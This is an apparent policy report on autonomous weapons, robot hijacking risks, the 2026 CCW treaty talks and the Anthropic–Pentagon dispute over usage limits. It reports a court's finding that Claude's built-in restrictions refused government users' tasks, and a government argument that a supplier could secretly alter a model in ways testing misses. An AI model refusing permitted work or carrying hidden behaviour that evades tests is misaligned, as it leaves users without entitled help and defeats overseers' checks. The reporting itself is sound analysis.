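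Vermeer and colleagues' worst cases also involve robots with enough computing power on board to run the attacker's model. The basic R1 has just an eight-core processor, and Unitree offers a stronger computing module only with the EDU version. An attacker whose model was too large for the robot could run it elsewhere and send instructions over the internet. Sinha and colleagues warn that robots which rely on remote models are open to false commands. But network operators could stop a remotely run attack by cutting the connection. Vermeer and colleagues accept that a robot with less computing power would be less useful to an attacker, and suggest giving robots only as much as their jobs require.

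The final assumption, that there are millions of capable robots, is wrong today but could become true within a decade. Millions of robots are already in use if cars, drones and household machines count, but Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Manufacturers shipped only about 51,000 humanoids in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 combined. TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 a year by 2030. If shipments reach 50,000 in 2026 and then grow at a steady rate to that level, manufacturers will have shipped about 1.1 million by the end of 2030. Fortune cites another forecast that sales of advanced robots will exceed a million a year by the early 2030s.

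If each of these four assumptions independently had a 50% chance of being true in 2035, there would be about a 6% chance that all four were true. But they are probably not independent, because better AI would increase sales by making robots more useful, and would also help attackers find flaws. Vermeer and colleagues' warning is a much better reason to secure robots before there are millions of them than to expect a robot uprising soon.

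Vermeer and colleagues also leave out robots that an enemy state builds for its own wars. In their table, "general warfare" means an attack with machines that the enemy has hijacked inside the United States. They therefore do not address the danger that seemed greatest in the comparison of actors, that a major power could use its own robots to occupy another country.

### Reliance on Chinese robots

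A manufacturer controls its robots' updates, so it does not need to hijack them. It therefore matters which country makes the robots. Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode, while Fortune reports that the American companies Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if America came to depend on Chinese robots, China could use them for spying, sabotage and physical threats. Robotics Press reports that Unitree was named as a security concern for critical infrastructure at a congressional hearing in March 2026.

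Chinese companies' large share of world sales does not mean that America has many of their robots. China exported just over 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic robots" worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily, a category that may include robot dogs. Overseas customers provided 44% of Unitree's main revenue in 2025. Most Chinese humanoids therefore appear to have stayed in China, where a foreign hacker could find far more of them than a Chinese hacker could find in America. The Chinese government thus has its own reasons to want secure update systems.

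Spying is a more plausible danger than sabotage, at least in peacetime. The R1 has a camera and four microphones, and a robot could send recordings back to China for years before anyone noticed. Sabotage would be obvious immediately and could end Chinese robot exports for good. A government that expected to be at war might accept that loss, so the risk of sabotage would be greatest during a crisis.

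A criminal group or a third country could also hijack robots made in China. If those robots attacked an American port during a confrontation over Taiwan, many Americans would assume that China had given the order. Investigators could take weeks to identify the attacker, and a president who retaliated sooner might attack the wrong country.

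## International rules on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but anyone who uses one in a war must still obey the laws of war (international humanitarian law), which govern how armies fight. A different body of law, mainly the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may go to war. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons almost entirely within the laws of war, and so have focused mainly on protecting civilians.

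### What existing law requires

Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objects but not civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to check their targets, spare civilians where they can, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to review, before any fighting starts, whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

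Suppose a loitering munition recognises tanks perfectly and finds one parked beside a clinic. The tank is a military target, but whether the strike is proportionate depends on how many patients are in the clinic and what the tank is doing. Destroying a tank that is shelling a town brings a much larger military advantage than destroying one that has broken down. The munition's target profile contains none of this information. The crew could avoid the problem by launching the munition only over empty country and for no more than ten minutes. Existing law therefore already limits how armies can use such a weapon, but governments have never agreed how tight the limits must be.

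Russia thinks the existing law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also opposes new binding rules. Supporters of a treaty reply that the law places duties on states and people, not on machines, which leaves gaps in accountability, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. A commander who orders the killing of civilians commits a war crime. But if a munition mistakes an ambulance for a missile truck, a court may find that nobody intended or foresaw the deaths, in which case the state would still be responsible but perhaps no individual would be.

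Austria makes the more practical argument that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. For example, two governments can both endorse proportionality while one lets a weapon search for targets for ten minutes and the other allows ten hours.

Weapons reviews have a similar weakness. Türkiye, which has not joined the 1977 protocol, told the negotiators that it would review weapons only as far as its own obligations required. A software update can also change what a weapon recognises after lawyers have reviewed it. France and the United States both said in September 2026 that governments still had to work out when to review a modified weapon.

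### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many governments that want new rules favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls this approach a valuable framework. Government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 turning it into a text.

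In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS proposed banning the use of any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. The ban would also cover weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, the experts listed measures such as realistic testing, operator training and a rule that the weapon must not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement. States would also have to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

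The ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully is weaker than it looks, because using them is already illegal. It would also prohibit states from making, buying or transferring them, whereas existing law mainly governs their use. But a government would not have to give up any weapon it believes can be used lawfully.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions so that the text would do more than restate existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which is almost the same wording the 1997 mine ban treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such a weapon would be unlikely to hit civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

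The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon arrives. This rule would have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia attack, because a petrol station's propane tanks are not military by nature, even if an army uses them. The ban on targeting people would have prohibited the reported test near Bakhmut. Together, the two additions would cover the attacks that have caused most alarm, but the July 2026 draft contained neither.

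The experts weakened the draft before adopting it by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. Some of the remaining text repeated earlier conclusions. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with the law.

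The most useful advance was on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Hours before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not its intended purpose, according to a UN transcript. A drone that can choose its own targets would therefore count even if its manual told operators to choose them. In den Bosch also distinguished between a group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the machine picks. By this test, a brigade that sends a swarm against a formation of tanks has picked the targets itself, at least while the tanks stay together.

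### The wording on human control

Governments agree that people must keep some control over these weapons but disagree on how much. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty, argues that nobody can be held meaningfully responsible without "meaningful human control", a phrase the ICRC also uses.

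The two phrases reflect different reasons for requiring control. The draft treats control as a means of obeying the law, so a government confident in its weapon's accuracy could decide that very little control was necessary. If human control were required for its own sake, accuracy would not be enough. For example, a commander might release 50 munitions over 100 square kilometres for six hours. Some governments would consider it sufficient that the commander approved the launch and engineers chose the target profiles. The campaign's standard would also require the commander to understand what the munitions were likely to hit and be able to limit it.

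The agreed text did not settle this. Italy's delegate said the text recognises control exercised "directly or indirectly", which could include the engineers' choices. Türkiye said for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of an attack. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. If those interpretations prevail, an army could keep almost any practice it now regards as lawful.

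The December draft also uses "should", which is not binding, for most of the measures that give control any practical content, such as limits on area and duration. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) called for the measures on testing, training and review to become legal requirements. Even that might change little for some countries. Türkiye, for example, said it reads every "must" in the agreed text as referring only to obligations it already has.

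### The Review Conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework for separate protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties customarily decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They last adopted a protocol in 2003, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Procedure can also use up their limited time. Their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, and its president's nomination had depended on this shortened format, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

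The experts' mandate expired in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what would follow. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had proposed a slower timetable for reaching one. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker outcome than either proposal.

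| Mandate | Task | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' mandate, 2024–2026 | Formulate elements of an instrument | Undecided |
| Proposal by seven countries | Negotiate for 25 days and submit a draft protocol in 2027 | Binding on states that join |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate for 15 days a year and finish a draft protocol by 2028 | Binding on states that join |
| Adopted mandate, 2027–2028 | Draft an instrument | Undecided until the drafting ends |

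According to the legal news service Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already covers these weapons. In September, though, the US delegate had asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups on technical and legal issues. Türkiye and India were also reluctant. Türkiye said the talks should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and India wanted the experts to continue deliberating and to avoid stigmatising the technology. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

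The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both views have merit. The experts must now draft an instrument instead of listing what one might contain, and the United States and Russia did not block that. But either can still refuse a binding text in 2028, and neither has made any commitment. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had predicted that these two governments or others would probably veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

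Supporters of a binding instrument often say that 98 states supported one. That number comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the conference. The campaign monitored governments' positions, and no vote took place. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, a looser test than the campaign's headline suggests.

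Other counts differ because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 130 states had expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since its monitoring began. Only 76 had backed the experts' text as a basis for negotiations by early September, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Even if all 98 states are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, which is enough to win under a two-thirds rule but not when a single objection can stop them.

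### Votes and declarations elsewhere

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority, and treaty supporters do much better there. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Løvold reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The American position has hardened since 2024, when the United States voted for a milder resolution that passed the full Assembly by 166 votes to 3.

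These resolutions are not legally binding. The 2026 wording also left open whether the instrument itself should be, so a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for the resolution. The vote shows that very few countries oppose negotiations, but not how many would accept strict rules.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced voluntary declarations covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first in The Hague in 2023. The hosts did not invite Russia. About 60 countries endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined. The signatories include countries with significant armed forces, such as Britain, France, Germany and South Korea,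 but a voluntary declaration without the United States and China is a poor substitute for a treaty.

### A treaty without the major powers

Governments that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments have done before. In 1996 the parties to the convention tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and 122 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in December 1997. In 2008 a similar process led by Norway produced a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Governments could also go through the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade in 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

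The mine ban changed behaviour even among countries that did not join. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines almost stopped. The United States never joined, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991. It also stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, yet Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 as orders fell and political controversy grew. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise discourage manufacturers, investors and customers. Most countries will buy these weapons rather than develop them, so an agreement among buyers could matter.

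War in Europe has shown the limits of both treaties. Russia, which belongs to neither, has laid huge numbers of mines across Ukraine, and both armies have fired cluster munitions. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all withdrawn from the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack. A withdrawal made during a war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the mine ban instead.

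The bans held well while their members felt safe but began to fail when some expected an invasion, which is a serious problem for a treaty meant to preserve peace. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up than mines, because their military value is growing and they might spare a small country's scarce soldiers. A treaty that bound Finland but not Russia could make an attack on Finland slightly more attractive.

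Some countries that want binding rules also dislike the idea of a separate forum. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks outside the convention could deepen divisions. South Korea wants every major state to take part. The 98 states therefore may not all join a separate treaty.

A treaty could still be worth having if some states refused to join. Frontline states would give up less under a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people than under a broad ban, because they could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, ships and missiles. But some might reject even a narrow ban, since the countries that withdrew from the mine treaty wanted back a weapon that targets people. Supporters could prepare a separate draft while the Geneva experts work, which would save time if a state vetoes a binding text in 2028.

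### Checking what the software does

Inspectors often cannot tell whether a weapon is autonomous by looking at it, whereas they can count missile silos from a satellite photograph. Two drones may carry the same camera, computer and explosive and differ only in whether an operator or the drone's software selects the target. A software update can switch a drone from one mode to the other within minutes.

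Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and has secretly installed banned software on 50 of them. If the difference were visible, an inspector who examined 60 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one with the banned software. But the owner can remove the software before the inspector arrives and reinstall it afterwards. Inspectors would also need access to the code, and Türkiye has said that nothing in the agreed text should require states to share source code or training data. Armies have a legitimate reason for this secrecy, because an enemy who knows how a weapon recognises its targets can learn to deceive it.

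Investigators can sometimes establish after an attack whether a person controlled the weapon. In Zaporizhzhia, they had drones without antennas and computers with readable code. A more careful army would encrypt the code, and an antenna would not prove that anyone had used it. Armies could record each order to attack, along with what the operator saw, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record with an international body. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, but investigators could later use it to check whether anyone had altered the record. This would not catch an army that falsified the record from the start, or show whether an operator who approved a target had thought about it.

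Some rules need less verification than others. The mine ban has no routine inspections, and it works mainly because mines and their victims are easy to find. A rule against autonomous attacks on anything that is not military by nature could work similarly, since investigators can see what a weapon hit, though they would still have to show that the weapon was autonomous. Verification matters more when one side's secret cheating could make the other lose a war. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after joining it.

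### Which dangers a treaty would reduce

Rules based on the Geneva text would do little to address the concern that governments will start more wars if their own soldiers are safe. An army could comply fully with the law and still replace many soldiers with closely supervised weapons that attack only tanks and artillery. A treaty could address this concern only by limiting how far machines may replace people, which the Geneva text does not attempt.

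A treaty would do more to reduce escalation, because limits on the area and duration of use would keep some rival weapons from encountering each other. But a ban on targeting people would do little to prevent an incident like the one in the river valley.

A treaty also could not end an arms race unless the main competitors joined and trusted one another to comply. Its effect on repression would be limited because the weapons convention applies to armed conflict, not ordinary policing. The ICRC's proposed ban would help more, since it covers developing weapons that target people as well as using them, and the ICRC fears that such weapons would eventually be used in law enforcement. The ban would not cover decision-support systems like Lavender.

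Controls on transfers could keep finished weapons from some armed groups, but they could not stop a group from making its own by installing free software on a commercial drone. The ICRC is right to worry about proliferation, but states would have to address this kind mainly through controls on parts, explosives and software.

Rivals could reduce the danger of accidental war without waiting for a general treaty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their warships, including keeping clear of one another and not simulating attacks by aiming guns at each other's ships. Two neighbours could similarly agree to keep armed drones several kilometres from their border. Each could check the other's compliance by radar, without inspecting the drones' software.

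## Limits set by companies, courts and national law

While governments argue over a treaty, the limits on what armies and intelligence agencies do with AI come from national law and their contracts with suppliers. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by banning the company from federal business, and the two sides went to court.

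### The contract terms in dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Pentagon users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce them by technical means.

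In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied the company was essential to it.

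Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways that existing law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms.

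Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

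The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who had the right to rule out these uses, not about a planned operation. That right still matters because officials' intentions can change while a contract is in force.

### Two designations and two rulings

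On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under Hegseth's ban, a company that sewed army uniforms could not have used Claude to run its payroll.

Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies challenge decisions under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on the same day.

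Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one.

| Question | Judge Lin, California | Appeals court majority, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions were at issue? | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Was Anthropic the kind of risk the law covers? | No | Yes |
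| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the designation? | Struck down | Upheld |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems. But Lin's ruling stops other agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and stops the Pentagon from forbidding its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have forced the military to use Claude.

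Lin inferred retaliation from the timing and from the government's own words. The two limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The designation came only after the dispute became public, and in his memorandum justifying it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

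The appeals court majority gave more weight to the danger that Claude would fail the military. The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

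That fear doesn't fit the two disputed clauses very well. A contract clause cannot shut down a model during a battle, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the military has installed it. A model can refuse a task because of its training, but dropping the two clauses would not change that training. The refusals described in Lin's order came from the ordinary commercial version, which a public health agency was using.

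The government's better argument to Lin was that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each version, but a test might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The same is true of every supplier's models, though, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box". That left the government's distrust of the company, and the two courts disagreed about whether it had a lawful reason for that distrust.

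Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, read the 2018 law much as Lin had read the older one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henderson said the law's history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Hers seems the more natural reading of a law about sabotage, because a saboteur hides what the product will do, and Anthropic had put its limits in writing.

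### What has followed

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

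The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. Constantin reports that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. But the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos under a waiver, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

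That waiver is part of NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that Trump signed on 5 June. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system in government use without official approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects this demand to the dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The ban on disabling a system is easy to defend, since soldiers should not lose a tool mid-operation. The rule about conduct is broader, and a company could reasonably fear that public criticism would count against it.

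### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement and published some of the terms. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the published terms allow use for "all lawful purposes". They bar the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

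The difference would matter if the Pentagon approved an autonomous weapon under its own rules, which do not require a person to approve each target. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden Claude's use in that weapon, while the quoted clause in OpenAI's contract would not have. OpenAI relies more on other protections. Its models run in the cloud rather than on the weapon, it controls its own safety filters, and it keeps staff with security clearances involved. Running models in the cloud excludes some autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use them, but it would not prevent a model from choosing targets before the drone took off.

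After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The published wording is more specific than Anthropic's phrase "mass surveillance", but the word "intentional" could still allow an agency to collect information about Americans while watching foreigners. In an internal message quoted in the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place.

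Google had already dropped its published pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms in February 2025. In April 2026 the press reported a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful purpose. Under the reported wording, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks with companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Anthropic's refusal therefore did much more to change which models the Pentagon used than to limit how it could use them.

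### Whether suppliers or governments should decide

The case for leaving these decisions to governments rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling a tool the military depends on while keeping control over its lawful uses.

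There are also practical reasons against letting each company set its own limits. A headquarters might use models from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden tasks, and a planner in a hurry would have to remember which model allowed what. A right to refuse also protects refusals made for bad reasons. If one company may keep its model out of autonomous weapons, another may forbid the use of its model to defend a country that the company's owner dislikes.

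But a government's authority over its army does not obviously include a right to buy any product on any terms. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants". That concern is a good reason for the government not to buy Claude, but a weaker reason to order contractors to avoid the company.

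Allowing "all lawful uses" also gives elected representatives less power than it appears to. Congress writes the laws, but the executive's own lawyers decide what those laws allow, often in secret, and a court may never hear a challenge. An elected president still controls an army that follows such advice, but legislators and voters may not know what the president has permitted.

Suppliers can defend limits on the grounds that they know their product. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, just as an aircraft maker knows how much weight a wing can bear, and few people would call a weight limit a veto over the air force. This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons only while the models remain unreliable. The Pentagon can also reply that the armed forces know far more about weapons and can test a model in the conditions they expect. If the tests went well, Anthropic would need a different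 reason to refuse.

The company justifies its limit on surveillance by arguing that the law has fallen behind and that a government should not exploit the gap. Greater reliability would not remove the need for this limit, because a model that made no mistakes would be even better at monitoring a population. Critics can rightly answer that Congress should update the law, but that may take years, and a contract can restrain an agency in the meantime.

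Suppliers can also check a government that wants to abuse its power. If armed robots and surveillance software let a ruler manage with fewer police and soldiers, the engineers and companies that supply them are among the few people left who can refuse. This is the most important argument for letting suppliers set limits. Its main weakness is that a government can replace a supplier that refuses, as the events of 2026 showed when the Pentagon replaced nearly all of Anthropic's classified work within seven months. Refusal by one company only delays a determined government, though refusal by every capable supplier might stop it. The check would be weaker still if the government could ruin a company for refusing. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and few smaller suppliers could survive a proportionate loss.

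A company's limits also depend on whom it chooses to protect. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance covered Americans but not foreigners, such as people in Gaza or Tehran, and its terms allowed Claude to help analyse foreign intelligence. Laws can have the same defect, but a legislature can at least debate it in public.

### National rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

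Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do supervised defences that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. As an internal policy, it binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

In June, Trump issued NSPM-11, which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, thought the update could radically change the American approach. Modern Diplomacy reports that a classified annex covers the rules on autonomous weapons. If so, outsiders may not learn what has changed. If a supplier's contract forbids only what Pentagon policy forbids, it loosens whenever the policy does, unless it refers to the policy as it stood on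 a particular date. OpenAI says its contract refers to the policy in this way.

Legislation would be harder to change. The AI Guardrails Act, a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would stop the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation and from using AI for domestic mass surveillance. It would put limits close to Anthropic's into law, where they would bind every supplier. Elected legislators would have set them, which would address the objection that no one elected the people who set Anthropic's limits.

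China has published no comparable directive for its own forces. Its clearest statement is a position paper submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018, which lists five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any weapon has all five, and any weapon with a working off switch is excluded. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so nobody could recall them, but nothing suggests that they kept learning in flight.

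The American rule covers many more weapons than China's description does, but it mostly requires officials to approve them. China's description would support a ban, but on weapons that almost no army wants. Neither government has promised to keep a person in control of every attack. The American rule is still more useful to outsiders because they can read it and ask whether the Pentagon has followed it.

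### Surveillance at home and technology sold abroad

NSPM-11 rules out *unlawful* domestic surveillance, so its effect depends on what the law allows. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

The most important gap in American law concerns data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But apps also collect locations, and data brokers sell them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data, including the locations of phones in the United States, and did not believe it needed a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199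 for a bill to end most such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

Purchased data used to be less threatening because people had to interpret it. If an analyst takes ten minutes to reconstruct one person's week, doing the same for 100 million people would take more than 8,000 analysts a year. A model could do it in far less time and add each person's purchases and public posts. Every record might be lawful to buy, even though no judge would have approved the resulting file. This is the best support for Anthropic's claim that the law was not written with AI in mind.

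The European Union has stricter rules for the police. Its AI Act bans them from using live facial recognition and similar technology to identify people in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping, prevent an imminent attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. The Act also bans building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security camera footage.

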